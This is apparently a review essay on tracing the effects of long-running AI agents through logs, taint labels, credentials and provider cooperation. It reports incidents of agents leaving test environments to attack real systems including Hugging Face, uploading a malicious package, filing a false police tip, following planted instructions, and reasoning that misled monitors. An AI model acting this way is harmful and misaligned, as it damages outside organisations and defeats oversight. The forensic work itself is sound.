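Any of these logs would fit on an ordinary disk, but keeping them for many machines over many months is more expensive. Ying and colleagues cite an industry estimate that intruders go undetected for more than 188 days on average. At the rate in their data, one machine would produce 26 TB in that time.

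Averages are less useful for choosing a recorder because agents work in bursts. In the *TraceLab* (2026) data on coding agents, 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second, while the 4.9% that took over a minute made up 92% of all tool time. A recorder that easily handles the average rate may still lose events during a long build.

The recorder is also more likely to lose an event during a longer run. If it has a 1% chance of losing an event in any given hour, and the hours are independent, the chance that the log is complete is 0.99³⁰ = 74% after 30 hours and only 7% after 11 days. Numbered records, which show where the gaps are, are therefore more valuable for longer runs.

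### Making the log smaller

Lossless reduction stores the same records in less space, whereas lossy reduction deletes records that seem unnecessary.

DEHYDRATOR is a lossless method, but it starts from a provenance graph that leaves out much of the original log. For each event, the graph has only the source, the target, the time and the operation. This brings the average from 39 GB down to 1.6 GB. By default, the graph doesn't include process numbers, so an investigator who might need them has to add them beforehand. DEHYDRATOR then reduces the graph further:

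1. It replaces repeated values with short numbers, and each time with its distance from the earliest one. If the earliest time is 1522706824, for example, 1522706865 becomes 41. The events now take about 405 MB.
2. It combines all the events that lead into the same object into one entry, grouped by operation and time. This leaves about 76 MB, plus a table for looking up the sources.
3. It trains a small neural network to reproduce each entry from the object's number, and saves a list of corrections for the characters the network gets wrong.

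The result averages 247 MB, 84.55% smaller than the graph. The third step makes the data larger, mainly because of the corrections, but Ying and colleagues include the step so that the system can answer many queries at once.

It isn't clear that the network is worth using. Storing a graph took 53 minutes on average on a machine with a graphics processor, or 13% of the time the logs covered. At the same ratio, storing a 30-hour run would take four hours. Queries averaged 32 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for Neo4j, an ordinary graph database. When the search went back five steps, DEHYDRATOR needed more than 10 minutes for most starting points. A company that rarely searches its logs might do better to stop after the second step of the storage process and load the data into a graph database when it needs to search them.

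DEHYDRATOR groups events by their target because analysts usually search backward from an alert. To find what an agent affected, an investigator has to search forward, which is faster if the events are grouped by source. With DEHYDRATOR, they would first have to decode the whole graph or build a second index.

Lossy methods can remove evidence that matters when investigating an agent. The table shows three of the rules that Ying and colleagues review, applied to the example.

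| Events the rule removes | Reason for removing them | What the rule could hide in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Those involving temporary files and other objects that no longer matter | They don't affect the system's later state | A script that the agent created, ran and deleted |
| Repeated events between the same two objects, if the source received nothing new in between | One event is enough to show the connection | How long the altered notes file was in place, if one program changed and restored it |
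| Reads of files that nobody writes to | Such files can't pass on anyone's changes | The agent's read of the deploy token |

The third rule is the most dangerous here. Nobody wrote to the token during the run, so the rule would delete the record of the agent reading the token, which is one of the few local signs of how the agent changed the production configuration. Exempting every file that contains a password or token would make the rule safer. Another method in the same review has two versions. The first keeps the events needed to trace where an object came from. An investigator needs the second, which also keeps the events needed to trace what the object led to.

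A recorder can also avoid collecting most events. *AgentSpy* (2026), a system for observing coding agents, limits Linux Audit to the agent's account and process tree, and AgentSight's kernel filter does much the same. This keeps the log small but leaves out the nightly job.

### Searching a long record

A forward search reads each event once, so its running time grows in proportion to the log's length. Comparing every pair of actions becomes impractical much sooner, since 200 tool calls have 19,900 pairs but 10,000 calls have about 50 million.

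Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, avoid most of these comparisons when they reconstruct dependencies from a transcript. Their system collects the file names, web addresses and identifiers in each call's output, and adds a link when a later call uses one of them. It then uses a language model only for the uncertain cases, because asking a model to find all the dependencies in a full transcript doesn't scale. To check the links, Wu and colleagues marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten transcripts. They haven't tested the system on very long transcripts.

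Anthropic also ran a search that took little compute before one that took more when it looked for more break-ins. The first stage scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search would therefore have missed any break-in that the first stage didn't flag. An earlier search, which relied on an agent to find the relevant transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one from January.

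Another way to cut the work is to learn what a machine normally does and flag everything else. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such detectors on provenance graphs from customers of two commercial security services. On a machine that was not under attack but whose activity kept changing, three of the detectors flagged more than 23% of the harmless objects.

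The detectors were also tested on a server where attackers had installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The best one, Nodlink, found 86% of the malicious processes but also flagged 39,830 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 18.5%. The most conservative, Orthrus, raised nine false alarms but found only nine of the 31,729 malicious objects. At a constant false positive rate, a run ten times as long produces ten times as many false alarms.

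Grouping the alarms helps a lot. Nodlink's false alarms came from only about 320 distinct programs, because the same program can run thousands of times. Xiao and colleagues also grouped processes with similar behaviour and treated the common ones as harmless, which lowered the false positive rate from about 25% to 10%. But if an agent repeats the same damaging command all night, this method could treat the command as harmless. An agent's activity changes with each task, so these detectors would probably raise many false alarms about it. They can suggest what to examine first, but unusual behaviour is weak evidence that an agent caused something, and normal behaviour doesn't rule it out.

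### How marks spread

A log grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, but the number of falsely included objects can grow much faster. Programs that read a marked file can become marked themselves, and their output can then spread the mark to others.

Suppose a fraction f of a server's files are marked, and a process reads r files at random before it writes anything. Each read has a chance of 1 − f of missing the marked files, so all r reads miss them with probability (1 − f)^r. The process's output is therefore marked with probability

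1 − (1 − f)^r.

| Share of files already marked | 10 files read | 50 files read | 200 files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Each marked output then raises f for the next process. For example, a server might have 10,000 files, one of them marked, and each process might read 50 files at random and replace one at random. The number of marked files would at first double about every 140 processes. On average, the marked share would reach 1% after about 1,000 processes, 10% after 2,200 and half after 8,000. A few large builds could start 8,000 processes.

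Real programs don't read files at random, and this often slows the spread. Many of the files a compiler reads are system libraries that nobody changes during the run. If 45 of the 50 files are such libraries and 5% of the rest are marked, the chance that the output is marked falls from 92% to 23%. Each user's programs also mostly read that user's own files, so marks may spread slowly between users. When King and Chen searched a one-day log backward from a modified login program, only 3.4% of the objects in the log were connected to that program.

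Other departures from random reading speed up the spread. If every program reads the shared package cache, one marked file there can mark them all, even though it is only 0.01% of the files on the server. A process that runs for days also keeps reading, so r grows. After 1,000 random reads with 1% of files marked, it is almost certain to have a mark. Splitting the process into separate tasks helps because r restarts at zero for each task.

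### Labels in a model's context

On a long run, a model's context can collect so many labels that every piece of data ends up with all of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this label explosion.

Some kinds of label can change only a limited number of times. In *APPA* (2026), a label records who may read the data and how trusted it is, and each update can only make the label more restrictive. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can change at most 11 times, however long the agent runs. Once it reaches the most restrictive value, every later action gets the same label. APPA also keeps an append-only log of events, so the history is still available after that point.

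Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through teams of agents on randomly generated tasks with up to 20 tool calls. Some calls returned sensitive data, and any agent that received it kept the label permanently. Labels spread further than they would have in an ideal team, where agents pass results directly to those that need them, and the gap grew with the number of calls a task needed.

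Adding agents reduced the spread of labels because each agent had its own context. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Letting more agents contact each other directly reduced the spread too, because messages didn't have to pass through other agents and label them. But connecting every pair takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor them all. Even the best arrangement didn't stop the spread. The simulation didn't use a language model, so the results show how the team's structure affects the spread but not how quickly labels would spread in real work.

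A tracker can assign narrower labels if it is allowed to make mistakes. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affect each tool call and drops the labels of the others. In a test with a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. If a long run were like 30 independent episodes, the chance of at least one miss would be 70%. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that otherwise couldn't work, but it means the labels are not a guaranteed upper bound.

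*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much information came from each source. These labels could help an investigator decide what to check first, but to rule something out, the investigator would need proof that the amount was zero.

### Slowing the spread

Giving the agent a fresh environment for each task can keep marks from accumulating. AgentSpy starts every run in a new micro virtual machine from the same unchanged disk image. In the model with 10,000 files, eight runs of 1,000 processes would each mark about 1% of their files, whereas a single run of 8,000 would mark half. However, each new machine may have to download packages and rebuild caches, and a company that wants to investigate later has to save the changed parts of each disk before deleting it.

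Large teams of agents may need separate machines anyway. Martin reports that in the second Fermat project, one shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. In the final team, each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents still shared code through a Git repository and notes through a database, so they could affect each other through both.

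Checkpoints with reviewed merges control what leaves each environment. Every agent in that team worked on its own Git branch and had to submit its changes to the main branch, where a program checked the proofs. Anthropic's guide to long scientific runs similarly recommends that the agent commit its work after every meaningful step. Small commits make it easier to see what to undo if someone later finds a mistake.

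Human review is slow. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, to read the code from the first Fermat project. A proof checker can replace most of that reading, but there is no equivalent for a build script. Accepted changes also stay marked as the agent's, because the reviewer may have missed something.

Narrower credentials remove routes, and short-lived ones limit when the agent could have used a route. If the deploy token in the example had expired at noon on Monday and the agent had no way to renew it, the agent couldn't have used it to change the production configuration on Tuesday. But someone has to issue a new token for each task, and an agent whose token expires at night may have to wait until morning.

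A system can also store labels with an agent's memory, as Cai and colleagues do in NeuroTaint. If the agent reads a bad document, an investigator then has to suspect only the sessions that loaded a labelled item, rather than every later session with access to the memory. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels with the agent's saved state and uses them as the starting labels for later requests. It also tracks implicit flows through branches and loops, which makes the labels spread further. Stored labels narrow the search only if every program that copies or rewrites a note preserves its label.

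### Summaries and saved notes

Restarting an agent empties the model's context, but the agent's earlier work can still influence what it does next. A context has limited space, so on a long run the harness may replace older messages with a summary. The model writes the summary from everything in its context at that point, so the summary gets the labels of everything in that context. If the next session starts from the summary, its actions get those labels too.

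Suppose the agent in the example read a web page on Monday that falsely described a test as unreliable, and the summary says to skip that test. After a restart, the agent still skips the test because of the page, even though the page is no longer in the context and a search of the new session for its address or text finds nothing.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that summarising can delete an exact identifier or date that someone needs later. A summary can therefore keep an instruction but lose the evidence of where it came from. Their survey also covers other things that outlast a session, such as task lists, credentials that still work after their owner meant them to expire, and conditions that trigger an action later. Of the 435 works they reviewed, more deal with storing and retrieving such information than with correcting or removing it, and the fewest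 deal with rolling it back.

If an agent has based other notes on a false one, an investigator has to find those notes as well as delete the original. Finding them requires every version of each note and summary, and a record of what was in the context when the model wrote it. A full transcript kept outside the agent's control provides most of this. Text takes little space compared with kernel logs, so storage should be cheap, but the transcript may contain passwords and private data that need protection.

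### Comparing the methods

In the table, entries marked M are based on measurements and those marked R on reasoning. Most of the measurements come from short tests, so even the M entries are uncertain for a 30-hour run. The kind of bound each method gives and what it omits follow from how the method works, and each bound holds only under the assumptions given for that method.

| Method | Kind of bound | Growth of cost with run length | Growth of false inclusions | Main omission |
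|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable set from permissions | Upper | None unless permissions change (R) | None unless permissions change, but the set starts large (R) | Access nobody knew about |
| Tool-call log | Lower | In proportion to the number of calls (R) | Little or none (R) | What each command did |
| Kernel record of the agent's processes | Lower; also rules out direct actions if complete | In proportion to the number of events (R) | Little or none (R) | Effects through other programs |
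| Comparison with a backup | Neither | Depends mainly on the size of the disk (R) | Grows with other people's changes (R) | Restored files and remote changes |
| Private overlay | Both, for net changes inside it | Grows with the amount of changed data (R) | Little or none (R) | Effects outside the overlay |
| Forward search of the whole machine's events | Upper, for that machine | In proportion to the number of events (R); about 6 GB of raw log an hour in DEHYDRATOR's data (M) | Can accelerate as marks spread (R) | Effects on other machines |
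| Detection of unusual behaviour | Neither | In proportion to the size of the graph (M) | In proportion to activity at a constant error rate (R); rates above 23% for three of five detectors (M) | Damage that looks routine |
| Taint tracking of explicit flows inside programs | Lower, for influence | In proportion to the instructions tracked (R) | Slower than with marks on whole processes (R) | Influence without copying |
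| Labels on a model's whole context | Upper, for explicit flows | In proportion to the number of calls (R) | Rises until most actions have the same labels (R) | Influence through the choice of action, and labels lost between systems |
| NeuroTaint's estimates of influence | Neither | About 0.25 seconds per step (M) | Unknown for long runs; 16 false alarms in 200 short cases (M) | Influences that the text comparison and the model both miss |
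| Rerunning affected programs with Retro | Narrows an upper bound | 100 to 150 GB of logs a day during continuous builds (M) | None found in ten test attacks (M) | Remote services and the agent's own decisions |

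## Remote services, shared credentials and groups of agents

In the example, the kernel log on the agent's server shows only that the agent read the deploy token and connected to the production service. The service's own log shows that an account called `deploy` changed the production configuration, but it doesn't contain the agent's name or process number. An investigator has to connect the two logs before they can add the configuration (object 7) to the lower bound.

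### Matching a connection to a request

Suppose the logs for Tuesday contain these entries:

| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's server | 11:00:02 | The agent's shell reads the deploy token |
| Agent's server | 11:00:05 to 11:00:07 | The shell has a connection open to the production service |
| Production service | 10:58:41 | `deploy` reads the configuration (request 8101) |
| Production service | 11:00:06 | `deploy` changes the configuration (request 8102) |
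| Production service | 11:03:20 | `deploy` changes the configuration (request 8103) |

The clocks on two machines rarely agree exactly. If they can differ by up to ε, a request with time s in the remote log could belong to a connection that was open from a to b if

a − ε ≤ s ≤ b + ε.

With ε = 2 seconds, the window runs from 11:00:03 to 11:00:09, and only request 8102 fits.

How much this match is worth depends on how busy the account is. If other programs make 60 requests an hour through it at random times, an average of 0.1 will fall in a six-second window by chance. If the agent had kept its connection open for an hour, about 60 would. The investigator may be able to use other fields as well:

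| Field | What it can identify | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Requests made while a connection was open | The account is busy or the connection stays open for long |
| Token | The credential | Several programs have the same token |
| Address and port | The machine and the connection | A gateway gives many machines one public address, and nobody kept its record of ports |
| Request identifier | A single request | The identifier is missing from the local records |

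The request identifier gives the most exact match. Many services number each request and return the number in their reply. If the agent's command printed the reply, the harness saved it in the transcript, where the investigator can search for 8102. The kernel log won't contain the number, because programs usually encrypt such connections. A recorder could still get it by hooking the encryption library, as AgentSight does for messages to and from the model. Some services also let the client choose an identifier, but that is weaker evidence because any program can send any value.

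Even an exact match between an agent's actions and a remote service's log covers only the first service the agent reached. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test run in which an agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one belonging to a security company that the agent hadn't known about. Identifying those systems would take PyPI's record of downloads or traces on the systems themselves, because matching the agent's upload to PyPI's log would not have identified any of them.

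### A token with several users

If the agent, two other agents, the build system and a developer all use the deploy token and connect through the same gateway, the service's log has the same account, token and address for all five.

If recorders covered all five and only the agent had a connection open at the right time, the investigator can attribute request 8102 to the agent by elimination. But if the developer's laptop has no recorder, the developer could have made the change while the agent only read the current settings. In that case, the configuration stays in the upper bound, but it can't go into the lower bound unless the transcript contains the service's reply. The token may also have users nobody knows about, since anyone who could read it could have copied it.

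If two agents had connections open at 11:00:06, the investigator may be able to tell that one of them made the change, but not which one. That is enough to restore the configuration and replace the token, but the company has to check both agents' other work.

Agents can also influence each other through a remote service. For example, one agent might write a note on a shared wiki on Monday, and another might read it on Tuesday and change a file because of it. The kernel logs record two connections to the wiki, a day apart. The wiki's edit history can show which agent wrote the note, but only if the agents have separate accounts.

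### A credential for each run

The company can avoid most of this guesswork by giving each run its own token. When a run starts, a program creates the token and records its identifier along with the run, the agent and the person who started it. The remote service logs the identifier with every request, so the investigator can look up which run made the request. The log should contain only the identifier, since anyone who can read a full token in the log can use it.

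The service has to allow many tokens for one account, log which token each request used, and keep the log long enough for an investigation that starts late. The company also has to make the old shared token inaccessible to the agents. Otherwise an agent could still use it, and its requests would be indistinguishable from those of others using the token.

If the service allows only one token, the company can set up a proxy, a program that passes on requests. Each run identifies itself to the proxy with its own credential. The proxy logs each request and adds the shared token, which the agents never see. This requires nothing from the remote service, but any request that bypasses the proxy will be missing from its log.

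Giving each run its own token shows which run's token someone used, but it doesn't prove that the run itself used it, because an ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. The service can instead require the client to sign each request with a private key, which helps if a separate program or device holds the key and signs requests without revealing it.

### Signed delegation chains

When one agent hands work to another, the company may also want evidence of who authorised it. A signed delegation chain can provide this. Suppose a developer lets an agent manage the production configuration, and the agent asks a subagent to check one setting:

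1. The developer signs a statement that gives the agent's key permission to read and change the configuration until 15:00 on Tuesday.
2. The agent's harness signs a second statement that gives the subagent's key permission to read one setting.
3. The subagent's harness signs the request and attaches both statements.
4. The service checks the signatures, the expiry time and the permissions. It then logs the whole chain with the request.

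Each statement can pass on only permissions that its signer has. If P₁ is what the developer allowed and Pₙ is what the last statement allows, the service checks that

P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ

and that the request is within Pₙ. In this case, the service would refuse if the subagent tried to change the configuration.

Delegation chains require much more of the remote service than separate tokens do. The service has to have the developer's public key, interpret the permissions, verify every link and reject requests without a valid chain. A company can add this to its own production service, but can't expect it from every outside website. Neither method helps with a public web form that doesn't require a credential.

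The chain is evidence that the developer gave permission, but not that they asked for a particular change. If a web page contains planted instructions to alter the configuration and the agent follows them, the chain looks the same as if the developer had asked for the change.

### Agent, run, instruction and operator

Attribution can mean identifying the agent, the run, the source of the instruction or the operator. Each needs different evidence.

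| Question | Useful evidence | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Process tree, credential | The agent on the company's server |
| During which run? | Run identifier, start and end times | The run from Monday 9:00 to Tuesday 15:00 |
| Whose instruction led to the action? | Full transcript, including everything the agent read | The user who asked for the build repair, or whoever wrote something the agent read |
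| Who operated the agent? | Records of the server and of the model provider's account | The company |

In OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, each conversation is a session with a readable name and a random identifier. Each user interaction within a session is a run with its own identifier, so these runs are much shorter than the 30-hour run in the example. OpenClaw also keeps files on scheduled jobs and on tasks delegated to subagents. Most of its records are in a hidden directory in the user's home directory. Some logs are in `/tmp`, which many systems clear when they restart, so an investigator should copy those first.

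The source of an instruction is harder to establish. OpenClaw accepts messages through several services, including Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who were not their owners. An agent may therefore have followed an instruction that its owner had no part in.

For Gruber and Hilgert, the central question is what the agent did compared with what the user requested, knew or intended. An investigator can answer it by sorting the agent's actions into four classes:

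| Class | Meaning | Possible case in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | The user asked for the action | Editing the source file, if the user named it |
| Derived from an ambiguous instruction | The request could reasonably include the action | Editing the build script to "repair the build" |
| Self-initiated | No instruction covers the action | Overwriting the notes file |
| Indeterminate | The evidence is missing or contradictory | Any action whose instructions survive only in a summary |

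The change to the production configuration could belong in any of these classes. If the user mentioned deployment problems, the change may have come from an ambiguous instruction. If nobody mentioned production, the agent probably initiated the change itself, unless it was following instructions planted in something it read. Planted instructions don't fit the classes well, because the user didn't ask for the action but the agent didn't come up with it alone. The investigator should separately record where those instructions came from.

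The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It had since restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

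These experiments test causes more directly than reading the transcript does, but they give rates over many attempts and can't establish with certainty what caused the original action. They also require access to the same version of the model.

### Tracing an agent through its model provider

An outside organisation usually doesn't have the agent's files. It can see requests to its own service, while the model provider can see prompts and replies linked to a customer account. Neither can connect them alone. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the attack traffic offered no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible, according to Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*. They propose a protocol that works while the agent is still active:

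1. An authorised organisation, such as a law enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. They call this signal a canary.
2. It notes when the agent reads the signal, and sends the signal and a narrow time window to each participating model provider.
3. Each provider searches the model inputs from that window.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions and finds the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend a customer, or return the results for further investigation.

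The signal can be a random string, such as a reference number in a support message. The string is easy to search for, but an agent's software may remove it when summarising or transcribing the text. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also rewrite every incoming message before it reaches the provider.

For those cases, Chocron and colleagues combine properties that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood and the topic of the call. They choose properties the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes the agent less effective. The provider looks for sessions with at least m of the k chosen properties.

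Suppose k = 5, and each property occurs independently in 10% of ordinary sessions. If the provider requires all five, an ordinary session matches with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, which gives an average of 0.1 false matches among 10,000 active sessions. Requiring only four of the five raises the average to 4.6, but makes evasion harder because the operator has to suppress at least two of the chosen properties instead of one. If there are 30 possible properties and the operator doesn't know which five to expect, they would have to suppress 27 to be certain of avoiding a match.

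Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic dialogues and added three, five or nine properties to some of them. For web agents, they put signals in 10,000 real web pages and used about 200,000 unmarked pages for comparison. They also built an agent that attacks websites and gave it 15 hacking challenges, with 300 unmarked sessions for comparison. They report near-perfect detection with exact strings when the operator doesn't try to evade it, and say the combined properties withstand rewriting.

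The hacking comparison is small for a method meant to search a large provider's logs. Even if none of 300 unmarked sessions matched, the true rate of false matches could be around 1%, which would produce about 100 false matches in 10,000 active sessions. The protocol also needs an honest provider that keeps logs, and it does not cover operators who run models on their own computers. If the agent starts its own connections, the organisation has to predict where the agent will go next and place the signal there.

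If an action has already happened, the provider may still be able to search for text the agent received at the time. Chocron and colleagues allow any long enough piece of the agent's input as a signal if it is unique within the time window. In the example, if the production service's reply had a long random request identifier and the harness passed it to the model, the provider could search for that identifier. A short number like 8102 would be less useful because it might appear in many sessions.

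### Searching transcripts in place of remote logs

A company that ran the agents can search its own transcripts, even if it can't get the remote services' logs. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Starting on July 23, it reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. By the time Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

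In one incident, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. An investigator who treated every scanned target as possibly affected would have to check all of them, although the transcript contained evidence of a break-in at only one.

The July search missed a fourth incident, the January break-in. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. The wider two-stage search then found all four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test. A search with a 50% chance of finding each such incident would still find all four about 6% of the time.

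Transcripts can also mislead a model that reviews them. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. The agent's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, so they didn't identify any real harm. Searching for network addresses, commands and replies avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning about whether the environment was real.

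A search for break-ins may also miss other effects on the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe actions on real websites. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a token or fee requirement for data. In another, it submitted a sensitive form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a form on a police web page. Its task was to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything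 destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. An ambiguous instruction probably led to the submission, though a false witness statement is hard to reconcile with the ban on destructive submissions.

The model sent the tip on July 18. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28. The police also had a record of the tip, but their system had flagged it as spam. Both organisations had kept evidence of the action without knowing about it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

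Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. While that restriction holds, Anthropic can rule out direct actions on outside websites during those tests without searching the transcripts.

### Investigating from public records

Investigators outside the company that ran an agent may have neither its transcripts nor the remote services' logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares what different investigators can collect. A model's developer can examine its weights and training data. A company that uses the model can collect prompts, tool calls and logs. An outside investigator may have only the system's inputs and outputs, and no standard procedure exists for getting more from the provider.

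Public websites sometimes preserve part of the record of what agents did. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, seemingly built by OpenAI, that posted messages and shared data with each other on outside websites. Volunteers could read the posts but couldn't see who was running the agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the newly discovered sites had no confirmed link to any company as of September 10.

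The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining related activity that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026 (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). Using only public data, it found that agents had reached several organisations' staging systems, which are used to test websites before release. Some requests returned data, all of it already public as far as the company knows. It also found attempts to read configuration files and to get extra records from a database, but no evidence that these had succeeded.

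The agents had used public web services to visit other sites on their behalf. When this happens, the site's log contains the service's address and the log on the agent's machine shows only a connection to the service, so an investigator needs the service's records to match the two. In this case, some records were erased or inaccessible, and Majid and colleagues concluded that public information couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. The affected organisations might be able to rule it out using their own server logs, if those logs are complete and go back to March.

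## How the extent of the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion was established

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had logs and files that outside researchers usually lack, and both published detailed results. But neither company alone could establish the extent of the intrusion, and new evidence was still appearing in late September.

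### The agents' logs and Hugging Face's logs

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. It announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it didn't yet know which model was behind it. On July 27, it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups between July 9 and July 13.

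Much of this evidence came from logs in a sandbox, owned by neither company, where the agents had been running commands. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs and matched them with logs from its own dataset processors and other services. The sandbox logs contained the commands, and Hugging Face's logs helped show what the commands had done on its machines. Because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox logs, the agents may have taken more than 17,600 actions.

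Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so their number is a poor measure of the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the cloud service, they used an option that only simulates the result. An investigator who counted those commands as real changes would put untouched objects in the lower bound.

Some of the evidence was also encoded. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found in them after decoding the agents' data. If the company had stopped at the plain search, its list of passwords and keys to replace would have been incomplete.

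Hugging Face also had to correct its description of how long the intrusion lasted. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half. Of the 17,613 recovered actions, 4,914 date from July 9 and 10, before the agents entered its production systems. The shorter period is the right one for deciding which production logs to search, but finding out how the agents prepared requires the longer one.

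### How the two investigations met

According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. Nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes this reply as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also found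 the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

The server name is the strongest of these three matches. It is less likely to be a coincidence because the server was internal to OpenAI. The storage account credentials and some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used had been available on the public internet, so two unrelated intruders could have found and used either set. Together the three matches make a strong case, and the agents' transcripts later confirmed it.

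### What OpenAI confirmed and what it did not find

Hugging Face's production systems run on clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Each machine is a node, and root access to a node gives full control of it. Each worker in OpenAI's findings is a running copy of the program that processes datasets. A software image is the package of files that a container starts from.

| Finding | Status in OpenAI's report | Where it belongs |
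|---|---|---|
| Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers | Confirmed | Lower bound |
| Agents had root access to at least one production node | Confirmed | Lower bound for access; everything on the node joins the upper bound |
| Agents downloaded four private code repositories | Confirmed | List of data that agents read |
| Agents substituted a software image in a cache at OpenAI | Confirmed | Lower bound |
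| Agents exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to internet traffic | Possible | Upper bound |
| Another workload ran the substituted image | No evidence found | Upper bound, unless the search would have found it |

The second finding is a minimum, as the phrase "at least one" shows. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents operated across eleven nodes.

From July 9, a container that started under the name of a trusted image could have received the agents' version instead and run their code. OpenAI found no sign that any other workload had downloaded or run that version, but this rules out such a run only if the search would have detected it.

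OpenAI doesn't say which logs it searched. By July 13 the agents had administrator access to the server that held the image, so OpenAI could use that server's own logs to rule out workloads for at most the first four days. After that, it would need records stored where the agents couldn't reach them, such as a separate list of every image that each machine had started. Without such records, the other workloads stay in the upper bound, even though the agents may well have affected none of them.

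Hugging Face had better evidence for some of the things it ruled out. noze reports that the company compared its published software images and packages with their expected hashes, and they matched. A changed package would have failed this test unless the agents could also change the expected hashes. Records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read, but not the theft of a few passwords, which take up very little space.

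According to noze, Hugging Face also found no unauthorised commits or branches when it reviewed its source code. But OpenAI reports that on July 13 the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change, and triggered an automatic workflow that ran code. Someone then closed the request and deleted the branch without merging it. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face reviewed only what remained in the repositories afterwards. In that case, the repository belongs in the changed set, like the notes file in the example.

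The figures for stolen data also depend on which data is counted. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seem to be related to the tests OpenAI was running. That number excludes the company's own code and credentials, its internal database, and records of customers' search queries.

### From one agent to about 700

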